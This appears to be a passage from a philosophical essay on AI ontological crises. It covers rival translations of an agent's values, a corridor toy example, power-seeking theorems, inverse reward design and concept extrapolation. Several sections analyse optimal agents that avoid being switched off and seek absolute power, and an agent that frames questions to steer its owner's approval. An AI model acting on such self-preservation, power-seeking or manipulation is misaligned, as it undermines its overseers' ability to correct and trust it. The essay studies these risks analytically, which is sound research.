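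Irreversible choices can make two translations disagree even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the corridor's door has an even chance of opening tomorrow, and a builder offers the agent 0.2 to let him brick it up today. Under A, the agent refuses because it would give up an expected 0.5, while under B it accepts because it would give up nothing. The agent moves between the four open squares in the same way under both translations, but its response to the builder's offer distinguishes them.

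### When both translations want the key

A and B disagree about the key because only A values what lies behind the door. Suppose instead that the door leads to two rooms. One translation values the left room at 5 and the right room at 3, and a rival reverses these values. Under either translation, the agent buys the key when p exceeds 0.1 and would refuse to let the builder brick up the door. The translations therefore agree on creating and protecting the option, even though they disagree about which room to enter.

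This kind of agreement may be common. Two people who disagree about whether survival requires the same body, or about what counts as jade, can both save money and stay healthy. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about such agreement for the reward functions used in machine learning.

Suppose an agent can go left, where it will stay in a single final state x, or right, where it can choose between final states y and z. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Going left is best in the two where x gets the 3, and going right is best in the other four. Whenever left is better, swapping the rewards of x and y makes right better, so right is best in at least as many assignments as left. Right is also best when z has the highest reward, so it is best in more assignments overall. The proof for larger worlds uses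 the same symmetry.

The general result applies when the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, with some states swapped. Keeping more options open is then optimal for most ways of shuffling any given rewards among the states. If the agent cares about its average reward over the very long run, avoiding being switched off is also usually optimal, because a switched-off agent stays in one state for ever. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for instance, a move that gets the player killed leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves leave thousands of futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's score.

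The theorem applies only when the number of states is finite, the agent always knows which state it is in, and it follows an optimal policy. The required symmetries can also be hard to find when the environment is random in irregular ways. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

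Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can infer little about a particular agent from a result about most arrangements of rewards. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the first person's options would greatly increase the number of arrangements that favour crime, without making that person any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that designers try to choose good rewards and that some arrangements may be more likely than others.

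Thorstad's other example is more relevant to ontological crises. It replaces the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. We could reply that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same and value them alike. Accepting that reply would rule out arguing from the number of states, as the original argument about being switched off does.

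The number of options depends on how finely the model divides up the world, which changes in an ontological crisis. A model that treats diamond as one outcome gives the agent one option, while a model that distinguishes isotopes may give it several. The action that keeps the most options open may therefore change when the agent adopts a new ontology.

Rival translations share an origin and usually agree about everything in the old ontology, so they aren't random rearrangements of each other either. To apply the idea to them, we need a result that holds for every utility function, and Tarsney provides one. If one position gives the agent every lottery that another does, plus others, no expected utility maximizer does worse by choosing it, provided that the choice itself requires no sacrifice. Suppose the larger set also extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent could always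 shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Then every agent that prefers some outcomes to others strictly prefers the larger set, and will even run a small risk to get it. A general-purpose resource such as money might come close to extending an agent's options in this way.

In practice, though, gaining options usually means giving something up, and translations can disagree about whether that is worthwhile. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but not enough to justify the time it would take to earn. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources on the way. Even so, Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen desires are somewhat biased towards choices that leave them more choices later.

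In the corridor with two rooms, suppose the second translation assigns the right room a value of 7 instead of 5. The key would still be useful under both translations, but under the second the agent should now buy it whenever p exceeds 1/30. If p is 0.05, the agent buys the key under the second translation but not under the first.

Different kinds of power can also be valuable under different translations. We can adapt an example from Tarsney's proof to the history of jade. A collector will draw one of four stones at random: nephrite, agate, turquoise or coloured glass. Before the draw, she can buy one of two tools. The first lets her remove one stone. The second lets her make one stone three times as likely to be drawn as each of the others, raising its chance from a quarter to a half. On a broad reading of *yu*, the three real stones are worth 1 each and the glass is worth nothing. On a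 narrow reading, only nephrite is worth anything.

| Reading of *yu* | Value of removing a stone | Value of tripling a stone's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: anything but glass | 1 | 5/6 |
| Narrow: nephrite only | 1/3 | 1/2 |

On the broad reading she removes the glass, and on the narrow one she triples the weight of the nephrite. Both readings favour more control over the draw, but neither tool simply gives more control than the other. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which of any two positions an agent with unknown aims is more likely to choose.

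These examples support the dilemma's claim that foreseen differences often appear early. But the exceptions matter most where the stakes are highest. *Absolute power*, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer would rank any other position above it, and most would make large sacrifices to reach it if they would otherwise have very little power. So an agent might take the same long series of actions under either of two rival translations until it gained absolute power. It would then bring about whichever outcome its translation ranks highest.

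Agreement about gaining power is weak evidence of agreement about what to do with it. If an agent gives up 0.1 for a key that has an even chance of working, we learn that it values something behind the door at more than 4.2, but not what that thing is. As Thorstad points out, an agent that seeks a better position from which to pursue its goals may want to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

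A defender of the strict criterion can say that, in the case with two rooms behind the door, the translations differ as policies, since one includes the step "then turn left" and the other "then turn right". That is correct, and it answers the charge that the criterion treats them as the same. But it also means that an agent or observer has to follow each plan to its end to find every difference the criterion recognizes, because checking only the next step can miss some.

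### Options that the agent can't describe

An agent can fail to foresee an option either because it knows of no way to reach an outcome it can already describe, or because it cannot describe the outcome at all.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2013) draws a similar distinction in its theory of how beliefs should change when someone's awareness grows. People can discover new acts, new consequences, or new links between the two. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction was a new act with familiar consequences, electricity and explosions. Columbus discovered a new consequence. He presumably knew he might sink, turn back or reach India, but couldn't have listed a new continent among the possible results.

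If the agent knows about square 5 but doesn't know how to get there, the dilemma's third step is wrong, because the agent can look for a key even though it can't plan to use a particular one. Suppose searching lowers utility by 0.1 and has probability p of finding a way through the door. By the same calculation as before, the agent searches under A when p exceeds 0.1 and never searches under B. Similarly, someone who values a cure for a disease can pay for research without being able to describe the drug.

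The third step is more plausible when the agent can't describe the outcome. In the theory of growing awareness, a state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two. Karni and Vierø note that two acts that agreed on all the old states may differ on the new states created by adding a consequence, and that the person may then strictly prefer one of them. Similarly, rival translations that agree about the old outcomes can disagree about a new one.

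Under their rule for beliefs, the old states keep their relative probabilities. If two states had probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent, and the person gives new states a total of 20 per cent, the old ones fall to 60 and 20 per cent. Ordinary Bayesian updating does the reverse, ruling out some states and dividing their probability among the rest in proportion to the probabilities those already had.

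The theory constrains values less. One of its axioms, *invariant risk preferences*, requires a person to rank lotteries over known consequences the same way before and after the discovery. A and B both satisfy it, because it doesn't determine what the fifth square is worth. The axiom also assumes that the old values survive unchanged, which an agent can't take for granted in an ontological crisis. For example, a buyer who prized nephrite as the finest stone in the world might think less of it after seeing jadeite.

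Philosophers have questioned the rule for beliefs on similar grounds. In 2021 Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson described someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house when the partner had claimed to be working late. The person suspects an affair. Then someone suggests that the two were planning a surprise birthday party, which the person hadn't thought of. An affair now seems less likely relative to ordinary friendship, although the person had already considered both. If a discovery can change the relative likelihood of old possibilities, it could also change which old option is best, apart from any new option it creates.

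Every discovery of a new possibility surprises the people in these theories. Karni and Vierø call the decision makers in their earlier models myopic, because they always believe that their present list of possibilities is complete. But an agent that has been through one ontological crisis has good reason to expect another. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) is about the puzzle that we can't know what we are unaware of, yet we seem to learn which situations are likely to bring something new.

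An agent might respond by keeping its options open. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini explain in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that Kreps later reinterpreted the preference for flexibility in this way. The diner might want a long menu because something she can't foresee may change what she wants, not because she expects any particular mood. Nehring (1999) treats the preference as a sign of "anticipated unforeseen contingencies". So an agent can act on the thought that it may have missed something. Sometimes we can also tell afterwards what it had missed. Ahn and Sarver describe when comparing someone's choice of menu with their later choices shows that they had completely overlooked some of their future tastes. If its values haven't changed, an agent that turned down a free key last week and rushes through the open door today may have overlooked square 5 in the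 same way.

To decide how much flexibility to keep, an agent has to assign a value to what it doesn't know. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add "none of the above" to the list of known consequences. With two acts and two known consequences, this gives nine states, of which the agent can fully describe only four. The agent assigns "none of the above" a utility, which is high for an agent excited by the unknown and low for one afraid of it. A discovery may make the agent feel that less remains to be found, as when explorers filled in the map of the Earth, or that more does, as after the discovery of atoms.

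In the corridor, suppose the agent knows of only four squares and notices a crack in the wall of square 4. Widening the crack lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 and has an even chance of dropping it into something it can't describe, with no way back. If w is the utility of the unknown, the agent should widen the crack when w is more than 4.2. So an agent excited by the unknown widens it and a frightened one leaves it alone, although neither can name anything it might find. The dilemma is therefore mistaken if it implies that an unforeseen option can't affect present choices.

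If the agent can look through the crack and come back, w isn't enough for it to decide what to do. Suppose staying put is worth 4, and the unknown is equally likely to be worth 6 or 2, which also averages 4. The agent would keep the 6 but come back if it found the 2, so it would get 5 on average, and the chance to look is worth 1. To calculate this, the agent needs to know how much the unknown's value varies as well as its average.

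An agent could use past surprises to estimate the value of options it doesn't yet know about, but it would know only how it valued those surprises afterwards, using whatever translation it had adopted by then. The value of unknown options therefore depends on how the agent will translate its values. De Blanc's method gives new states only old utilities or averages of them, so nothing new can be worth more than the best thing the agent already knows. An agent in square 4 that expected to use this method would never give anything up to widen the crack. Armstrong's refactorings put no limit on the value of new cases. An agent that doesn't yet know how it will translate its values has little basis for choosing between these valuations.

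Karni and Vierø also leave to future work the anticipation of new *acts*, which growing abilities provide. Their "none of the above" covers unknown results of the actions a person can already take, but not actions the person can't yet imagine.

Even if the agent could put a value on its ignorance, that value wouldn't help it choose between A and B. An agent that can't describe square 5 can't compare a translation that values it at 5 with one that values it at 3. It has only a general attitude to whatever may lie beyond the wall. So the dilemma is correct about particular differences, which give the agent no guidance now.

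The difference between A and B can still matter to a present choice made by someone other than the agent. Suppose the agent's owner has seen the building plans and knows about square 5, an option the agent can't foresee. She has to decide whether to install A or B. The agent will behave the same way this year with either one, but her decision will determine where it goes if the wall ever comes down.

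## Can the choice between translations be put off or avoided?

The owner could avoid picking A or B by installing both, giving each a probability, and leaving the agent to deal with the difference if the wall ever comes down. This causes no problem while the agent can reach only four squares, because A and B agree about all of them. Once it can reach square 5, the two are strictly opposed, and the agent needs a way to act without having chosen between them.

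An agent could settle each ambiguity as it arises, pursue only outcomes that are good under every translation, ask people, or plan for the translation under which its plan scores worst. To compare these strategies, we need to know how valuable it is to keep the choice open.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose the door to square 5 is open, the agent is in square 4, and it thinks A and B are equally likely to be right. Staying is worth 4 under both. Entering is worth 5 under A and 3 under B, which also averages 4. But if the agent can find out which is right before it moves, it will enter if A is right and stay if B is right, which averages 4.5.

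| Probability of A | Stay | Enter now | Learn first | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 4 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

Picking the wrong square lowers the value by 1 under either translation, so the gain from learning equals the probability that the agent would otherwise pick wrongly.

Suppose the builder returns and offers a bonus of 0.2 for letting him brick up the door permanently. Accepting gives the agent 4.2. If the two translations are equally likely to be right and the agent has a probability L of ever learning which one is, leaving the door open is worth 4 + 0.5L, so the agent should refuse the bonus if L is more than 0.4. If the agent thinks A has only a 10 per cent chance of being right, leaving the door open is worth at most 4.1, and it should accept the bonus even if it is certain to learn which is right.

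Sometimes waiting is irreversible. If the door is about to lock for good, an agent that stays in square 4 loses access to square 5, just as it would if bricks blocked the way. If the agent thinks the two translations are equally likely and is sure to learn tomorrow which is right, it should accept a loss of up to 0.5 to wedge the door open until then.

In these sums, waiting helps only if the agent learns something before it decides. If it will end up tossing a coin, waiting gains nothing, because entering and staying are each worth 4 on average. This matters for people like the button's owner, who may never have had an answer to discover.

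The sums are also valid only if we can compare the two scales. If we multiply every value in B by ten, an agent with B alone makes the same choices. But the bonus, still worth 0.2 under A, is now worth 2 under B, so accepting it gains 1.1 on average. The open door is still worth at most 0.5, because it is useful only if A is right. The agent should therefore let the builder brick up the door, even if it is certain to learn which translation is right.

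Rival translations of the same values are easier to put on a common scale than unrelated moral theories are. A and B both inherit the old values of the first four squares, so it is natural to use the scale on which those values match. But an agent may have no shared values to set the scale if the crisis has eliminated the old outcomes too, as it might for a believer whose values all depended on God.

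### Settling each question as it comes

Armstrong argues that we need to sort only the objects we are likely to meet. If workers take any odd items off the conveyor belt before they reach a machine that separates red cubes from blue eggs, the machine needs no rule for a furry red cube. If the workers miss a few, the machine needs a way to handle those, but this is much less demanding than defining every possible object.

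It may also be impossible to make a good choice in advance. Armstrong imagines that Homer had programmed a machine to increase people's honour. The concept has since split into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, a code of conduct, vengeance and more. Telling Homer to adopt our concepts instead would not help, because ours will split too. The most he could have given the machine is a sensible way of extending a concept when it splits.

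We can also prevent some questions from arising. Armstrong says we don't have to work out how to treat a race of willing slaves if we never meet or create one. In the AXRP interview, he makes a similar point about human rights, which have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is fairly clear. It would be less clear if many Neanderthals were still alive. We could respond to such cases by drawing the line more widely or by preventing them from arising.

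That advice is sensible, but it isn't neutral between translations. Suppose the willing slaves would have excellent lives on one reading of "a good life" and terrible ones on another. If we never create them, we avoid the harm on the second reading but give up the benefit on the first, just as an agent that stays in square 4 gives up 1 if A is right. The advice also works only if nobody else creates them.

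Settling questions as they arise is risky when the first case allows no second attempt. The traveller to Mars may not wonder what survival means until they are standing in front of the scanner. They can still take the spaceship while they think about it and arrive a few weeks later, but a traveller who never thought to ask would press the button.

### Staying where the translations agree

The traveller who takes the spaceship is using a more general strategy of choosing outcomes that count as good under every translation. This strategy came up in the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a LessWrong post about whether a machine could learn a human concept from cases we understand and apply it safely to cases we don't. In the post's main example, an AI plans how to protect a diamond in a vault, and another program, the "reporter", answers questions about whether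 the diamond will still be there.

Some plans make the question hard to answer. For example, a machine might take the diamond apart molecule by molecule and put it together again. One commenter replied that the reporter only has to recognise easy cases, solve some of the hard ones that have a clear answer, and label the rest "ambiguous". A planner that accepts only a clear yes can still keep the diamond safe. Similarly, we can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding for every possible arrangement of molecules whether it is a person.

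This strategy can lose very little. A diamond maker that can sort isotopes could leave out carbon-14 and would lose only a trace of its material if carbon-14 turned out to count. The strategy loses more in the corridor, where the agent stays in square 4 for ever. It loses 1 if A is right, or 0.5 on average at even odds.

Sometimes the translations don't agree on any option. If a patient is in a permanent coma, doctors must either keep the body alive or let it die, and the two readings of survival rank these options differently. Doing nothing is one of the disputed options, so the doctors can't avoid the choice that way.

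When translations disagree, an agent may still compromise. Armstrong points out in the AXRP interview that people usually care less about each extra unit of a good thing, which makes it easier to combine different values. Most of us have never worked out how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but hardly any of the possible answers would lead to a world without art or a world without people. He suggests, for example, adding the logarithms of the different values. Suppose a city divides 100 coins between art and medicine and scores each plan by the sum of the logarithms of its spending on each. The best plan spends 50 on each. If medicine counts nine times as much, art still gets 10 coins, because the score falls without limit as spending on either approaches zero.

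Filan objected that this doesn't work for translations that are exact opposites, like the two readings of his wishes about his bank balance, because no balance is good on both. Armstrong agreed that strictly antagonistic values are very hard to combine, and called conservative combination more a placeholder than a full method. We could satisfy someone who wants human flourishing and someone who wants paperclips by producing some of each, but not if the second person wanted suffering.

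A and B disagree only about whether to leave square 4. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the values, and 4 × 4 is slightly more than 5 × 3, so the agent stays. But this isn't much of a compromise, because the agent acts just as it would under B alone.

### Asking people

If the agent's owner knows whether she wants it to go to square 5, the agent could ask her. Suppose asking reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1. By the earlier calculation, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of A is between 10 and 90 per cent.

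Armstrong has suggested a similar calculation for detecting when rival reward functions no longer agree on the best action. We average the best results that each function could achieve if the agent followed it alone, weighting each function by how well it fits the original examples and how simple it is. We then subtract the best result that the agent could achieve by following a weighted mixture of the functions. With equal weights, the difference in the corridor is 0 while the door is locked and 0.5 once it opens, which in both cases equals the value of learning. When the difference passes some threshold, the agent should become more cautious or ask for advice.

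Even so, Armstrong told AXRP that "ask the human" is a practical stopgap for current systems and will ultimately not work. He thinks it is harder to get the right translation onto the list of candidates than to choose it from the list. Suppose we train an AI system on videos of happy people. The danger is that it will consider only the videos. If it asks whether we want more happy people or more videos of them, most of the problem is already solved, because we can easily answer.

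An agent that understands its owner well may also be able to predict how her answer will depend on the wording of its question. In the old corridor she wanted it to stand in the last square, which was also three steps from the left-hand wall. She may say yes if it asks whether to go to the end, but also if it asks whether to keep its usual distance from the wall. The agent would then be choosing its own values and getting her to approve them. Armstrong suggests training such systems on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but a sufficiently capable agent could predict and influence that training as well.

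Her two answers might also show that she has no settled view. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't described in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. More questions help with the first kind. With the second, the owner has to form a view, and the agent's questions help shape it.

An ontological crisis may leave the agent unable to find the people it should ask. If its instructions define its programmers as beings made of carbon atoms, and its new model of physics contains only quantum fields, it has to translate "programmer" before it can ask the programmers how to translate anything else.

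### Planning for the worst translation

An agent can still be careful when it can't ask. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She is thinking only of grass and dirt, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that follows this function literally may drive into lava.

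They propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants, and interpret it in the light of the map for which she designed it. They assume that she tends to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour on that map. If w is what she really wants, the probability that she writes a particular reward function is proportional to

exp(β × the value, under w, of the behaviour it produces on the training map),

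where β is higher for better designers. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each w is, given what she wrote.

No path on the training map crosses lava. Any reward function Alice might have written is therefore equally likely under two candidates for w that differ only about lava, so the one she did write is no evidence for either candidate over the other. This is a reason for keeping both candidates, whereas the pragmatist uses the same kind of agreement to argue that two translations are the same.

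The experiments used grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers measured how often a robot entered a lava square, in four versions of the task:

- The robot had a separate indicator for each type of ground, including lava.
- It had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
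- It received 50 numbers describing each square, with no indicator for lava, and the researchers fitted Alice's reward function directly to those numbers.
- It received the same numbers, but a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and Alice's reward function used the labels.

In the first two versions, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava and did much better than one that took the reward function literally. It also avoided lava in the third version, although nobody had told it that lava existed. Every method did worse in the fourth version, where the classifier could mistake lava for the target. That version is the closest to an ontological crisis, because none of the robot's categories fit what it encountered.

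To plan its route, the robot samples reward functions according to their probabilities. It scores each route by the lowest reward that any sampled function gives it, and takes the route with the highest score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose this method because maximizing expected reward would have been the same as following the average reward function, which ignores the uncertainty. The two are the same for a robot that can't learn anything more before it acts. An agent that can learn should take its uncertainty into account even if it maximizes expected reward, as the corridor shows.

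Planning for the worst case, unlike averaging, requires choosing where to set the zero point of each utility function. That choice is arbitrary, but it can change which translation counts as the worst. The table shows the effect of moving the zero points of A and B in the corridor.

| Zero point | Square 4 under A and B | Square 5 under A and B | Choice by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 4 and 4 | 5 and 3 | Stay |
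| 10 added to all of B | 4 and 14 | 5 and 13 | Enter |
| Square 4 set to zero | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 | Stay |
| Square 5 set to zero | −1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | Enter |

None of these changes would affect an agent that had only A or only B. The planner needs a reference point, and here the choice of reference point determines what the robot does. If we set the starting position to zero, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. In the Lavaland tests, the best reference point was the average ground the robot would have covered in training, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

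The robot also did better when it took the worst case separately for each step instead of once for the whole route. This is more pessimistic than any single translation. Suppose one translation values two rooms at 5 and 3, and the other at 3 and 5. A day in each room is worth 8 under both, but the step-by-step method scores it as 3 + 3 = 6. The researchers think this method worked better because they could sample only a limited number of functions. The step-by-step method needs just one sampled function that treats lava as bad, whereas the whole-route method needs a single function that captures the worst case for every kind of ground at once.

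Sample size matters in the corridor too. If B has a probability of 1 per cent and the agent draws 10 translations, it will miss B about nine times out of ten and enter square 5. If it draws 500, it will almost certainly include B and stay. Entering is worth 4.98 on average, so the agent that draws 500 gives up almost a full point to guard against a 1 per cent chance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

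Planning for the worst can even make an agent close off its options. Suppose it is certain to learn whether A or B is right, and the builder offers it 0.2 to brick up the door. It will get 5 under A and 4 under B if it refuses, and 4.2 under both if it accepts. The agent accepts because that raises its worst case from 4 to 4.2, although refusing is worth 4.5 on average at even odds. It would refuse if it minimized its largest regret instead, since accepting could leave it 0.8 worse off than refusing, while refusing could leave it only 0.2 worse off than accepting.

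*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) later applied the same basic idea to a robot that learns from human demonstrations in which no one encounters water. The robot estimates how uncertain it is about the value of each kind of ground and avoids the most uncertain kinds. A lucky choice of initial rewards might also have kept it out of the water, but wouldn't have solved the general problem of ground whose value is uncertain. In simulation, the robot avoided dangerous ground completely in two of three scenarios and ran less risk than related methods in all three.

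*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose possible rewards have low variance, and treats planning for the worst case as one way to do this. But the two rules can conflict. Suppose square 5 were worth 6 under one translation and 12 under the other, so that entering it would be better than staying in square 4 under both. A worst-case planner would enter, but an agent that only minimized variance would stay.

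*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) combines the method with further questions to the designer. Its only assumption about the possible true rewards is that the robot has a probability for each and can update it. But this assumption is demanding for an agent in an ontological crisis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to perform well unless the candidates include something close to the true reward. Planning for the worst translation an agent has thought of doesn't protect it against translations it hasn't thought of.

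### The dog in the mirror

An agent can't pause, ask or take care unless it notices that its translations disagree, and it may not be able to notice this without knowing what people value. An example from the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* shows why.

Suppose a robot surgeon operates on a pet dog, and we want to know whether the dog will be healthy afterwards. One possible plan would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image. Every organ would work perfectly. But many of the molecules of life, like gloves, have left-handed and right-handed forms that aren't interchangeable, so the dog couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve within days. An owner who didn't know this about molecules would be baffled, because even an autopsy would show a healthy animal.

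The robot can't reject every arrangement it hasn't seen before, because it has to accept dogs in new places and positions, and geometrically a reflection is about as simple as a rotation. Some reflections are also harmless. If a machine turned the diamond in the vault into its mirror image, nobody would mind, because everything we value in a diamond would be the same. A new case matters only if it is "out of distribution with respect to our values", meaning that it differs from the training examples in a way we care about.

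The post has a more general argument for the same conclusion. It imagines a method that learns a concept from labelled examples and is never wrong when it answers yes:

1. People label a set of easy cases without making any mistakes.
2. The method finds at least one case outside that set where the answer is yes.
3. We add the new case to the labelled ones and run the method again.
4. If the method can always find another such case, it stops only when it has dealt with every case.

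The method would then have extended our concepts to situations so strange that we would have to revise them ourselves. The post argues that we revise concepts according to our goals. For instance, the organisers of a paragliding event had divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. When a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence, they had to decide which group the pilot belonged in, and that depended on why they were making the distinction. But the labelled examples covered only factual questions, such as whether the diamond was in the vault, so the method seems to have learned about our goals from data that didn't contain them.

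The post doesn't claim to have found a formal contradiction, and commenters raised several objections to its argument. One is that running a method on its own conclusions can't create information that wasn't in the original labels. The post's defenders agree, but reply that we don't know how much information those labels contain. Another objection is that errors accumulate. If the method is wrong once in 1,024 cases and makes about half a million additions, the chance that all of them are right is less than one in 10²²².

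The method might also keep improving forever without making significant progress. Suppose it judges whether essays are about astrology, and each round teaches it to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. Each round lets it handle new cases, but it never learns anything about essays with different words.

The most useful reply is that the method can stop at a safe set. It can accept anything that follows logically from the labelled cases, and perhaps somewhat more, and leave the rest unjudged. The post already argues against this reply, on the grounds that an agent has to understand our values to know when to stop.

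The objection holds for an agent that must find the exact point at which a concept stops working, but a cautious agent only needs to stay somewhere inside that boundary. It could refuse all mirror images, of diamonds as well as dogs, without knowing which of them are harmful. We would lose some good plans, and the post's defenders worry that a system that rejected every sophisticated plan couldn't compete with less careful systems. These drawbacks don't prove that the strategy can't work.

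The agent still needs some knowledge of our values, because every case is new in some respect, even if only in the date or the exact position of the dog. If the unlicensed pilots in the examples were all called John, Sarah or Kelly, the agent has to realise that their names don't matter. But it takes less knowledge to see that a difference might matter than to decide what to do about it. An agent that knows only that dogs have to eat has a reason to check the plan for the mirrored dog, even if it has no view on whether such a dog counts as healthy.

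### Adopting a translation without noticing

Some agents never reach a point where they could notice a crisis. The theoretical agent AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and adjusts their probabilities as evidence comes in. It moves from classical to quantum physics by the same kind of adjustment it makes after any other observation, so nothing marks the change as unusual.

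An agent can also pass from one translation to another in small, harmless-looking steps. Armstrong's counting machine starts with a record of red cubes and blue eggs, which fits "count the red objects" and "count the cubes" equally well. Suppose the machine records only colour. When it moves to a warehouse that also contains red eggs and blue cubes, it goes on counting red objects because it has no other way to extend its goal. If someone later gives it a sensor for shape, it already has a clear rule about colour, so it keeps that rule without ever having had to choose between the two translations.

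Armstrong proposes comparing each new model directly with the original examples rather than with the latest version of the goal. When the machine got its new sensor, it would re-examine the first cubes and eggs and find that colour and shape were both candidates. This requires it to keep those examples in enough detail to reinterpret them. If it stored only the word "red" for each object, it couldn't recover their shapes.

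An agent that adopts one translation without noticing will also misjudge the value of waiting. In the corridor, an agent that has adopted B this way sees no reason to give up anything for an answer about square 5, or to keep the door open while it looks for one. It will let the builder brick up the door for any bonus, however small. If it later goes back to its original examples and finds that A fitted them equally well, the door will already be bricked up.
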